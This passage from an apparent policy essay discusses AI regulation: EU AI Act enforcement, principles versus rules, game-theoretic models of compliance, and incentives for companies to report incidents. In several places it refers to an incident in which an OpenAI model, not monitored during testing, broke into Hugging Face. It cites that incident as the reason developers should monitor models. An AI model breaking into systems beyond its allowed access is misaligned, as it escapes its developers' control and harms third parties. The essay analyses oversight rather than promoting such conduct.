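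The executive branch is already acting without these bills. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, and that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An administration can start a practice like this quickly without a statute, but the next administration can end it just as quickly.

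### From principles to rules, and back to diligence

The EU has followed part of a plan that scholars proposed before it had any enforcement powers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advised governments to begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that advanced AI be safe and secure, and to make them more specific over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce than principles, which require someone to judge each case, but they go out of date more easily and encourage superficial compliance.

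Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators and third parties to closely monitor how companies applied the principles, and governments to urgently build their expertise. Their advice rested on seven assumptions, including that the risks were poorly understood, that developers were best placed to invent safety practices, and that developers' interests did not match the public's. They thought stricter rules might be better if these assumptions were wrong.

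Two years later, the risks are still changing fast, which favors principles. But some practices are no longer new. The Hugging Face breach showed why a developer should monitor a powerful model during testing, and OpenAI now does so. Schuett and colleagues' reasoning implies that regulators could turn that practice into a rule. The urgently needed expertise has grown more slowly. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

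A regulator can also weaken a strict duty without changing the law. Reed and colleagues examined European data protection and British financial regulation, where firms must achieve certain outcomes and, in theory, the reason for a failure doesn't matter. In practice, regulators issue guidance on how to comply, and they often suggest in their enforcement policies that a firm that followed it will only have to fix the problem for the future. The guidance is mostly about good internal governance, which can reduce risk but not remove it. Regulators therefore find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, and the duty to achieve a result becomes closer to a duty of "due diligence".

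The AI Act relies more on required procedures than on outcomes, but the same thing could happen to it. The Commission must take commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine. Christoph adds that companies that signed the code can expect more trust, and others more requests for information. Scholz's model supports rewarding cooperation in this way, as long as the reward depends on conduct. A signature is only a promise, and rewarding it alone would encourage the symbolic compliance that Edelman and Krawiec describe.

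Some softening is fair, because no regulator can reasonably demand that a developer never make a mistake, but it is harder to defend where a single failure could be a disaster. Baldwin and Black argued that a regulator must respond to its own performance and to changing conditions, as well as to each firm's behavior. On that view, the AI Office should withdraw guidance as soon as an incident shows that a company could follow it and still lose control of a model.

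### When to persuade and when to start higher

The small number of AI developers supports close supervision at least as strongly as it supports leniency. The case for persuasion starts from the fact that a regulator will deal with the same five or so companies repeatedly, as tit-for-tat requires. But agencies that regulate few firms are also the easiest to capture, and a small industry takes few resources to monitor.

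Fast technical change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but not to avoid penalties. A regulator can fine a company for ignoring a broad duty to monitor its models without specifying the software it should have used. Rapid change does rule out slow escalation, since a company may have replaced a model before the regulator finishes asking about it.

Competition makes gentle treatment riskier. In the earlier version of Scholz's game, a firm gained 5 by evading a flexible regulator and 3 by complying. Suppose a race with rivals raises the gain from evading to 8. One of the two conditions for steady compliance becomes

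d ≥ (8 − 3)/(3 − 0) ≈ 1.67

No company can meet this threshold, because d cannot exceed 1. However much a company values the future, it will do better by evading every other round. If the regulator makes strict treatment 5 units worse for the company, the two thresholds become 0.42 and 0.63, and a company with a d of 0.8 will comply again. Competition is therefore a reason to respond much more harshly to a violation, but not necessarily to begin with punishment. New York's $1 million fine would be far too small.

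Irreversible harm is a reason to start higher on the enforcement pyramid, because tit-for-tat responds only after a violation. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator needs the power to require prior approval or block the model in advance, including for internal use.

The regulators' lack of expertise gives them reason both to be lenient and to check what companies tell them. Like safety officers, they lose information if they punish every admission, but a company with something to hide can exploit a regulator that never checks. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors itself thoroughly produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance.

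Suppose a regulator would discover 20 percent of the incidents that companies conceal. A company that cares only about fines will report an incident if the fine for a reported one is less than a fifth of the fine for a concealed one. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their breaches, so the Commission has a reason to treat them more leniently than a company it caught hiding one. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. If leniency also covers that failure, other developers will have less reason to look for incidents they would then have to report.
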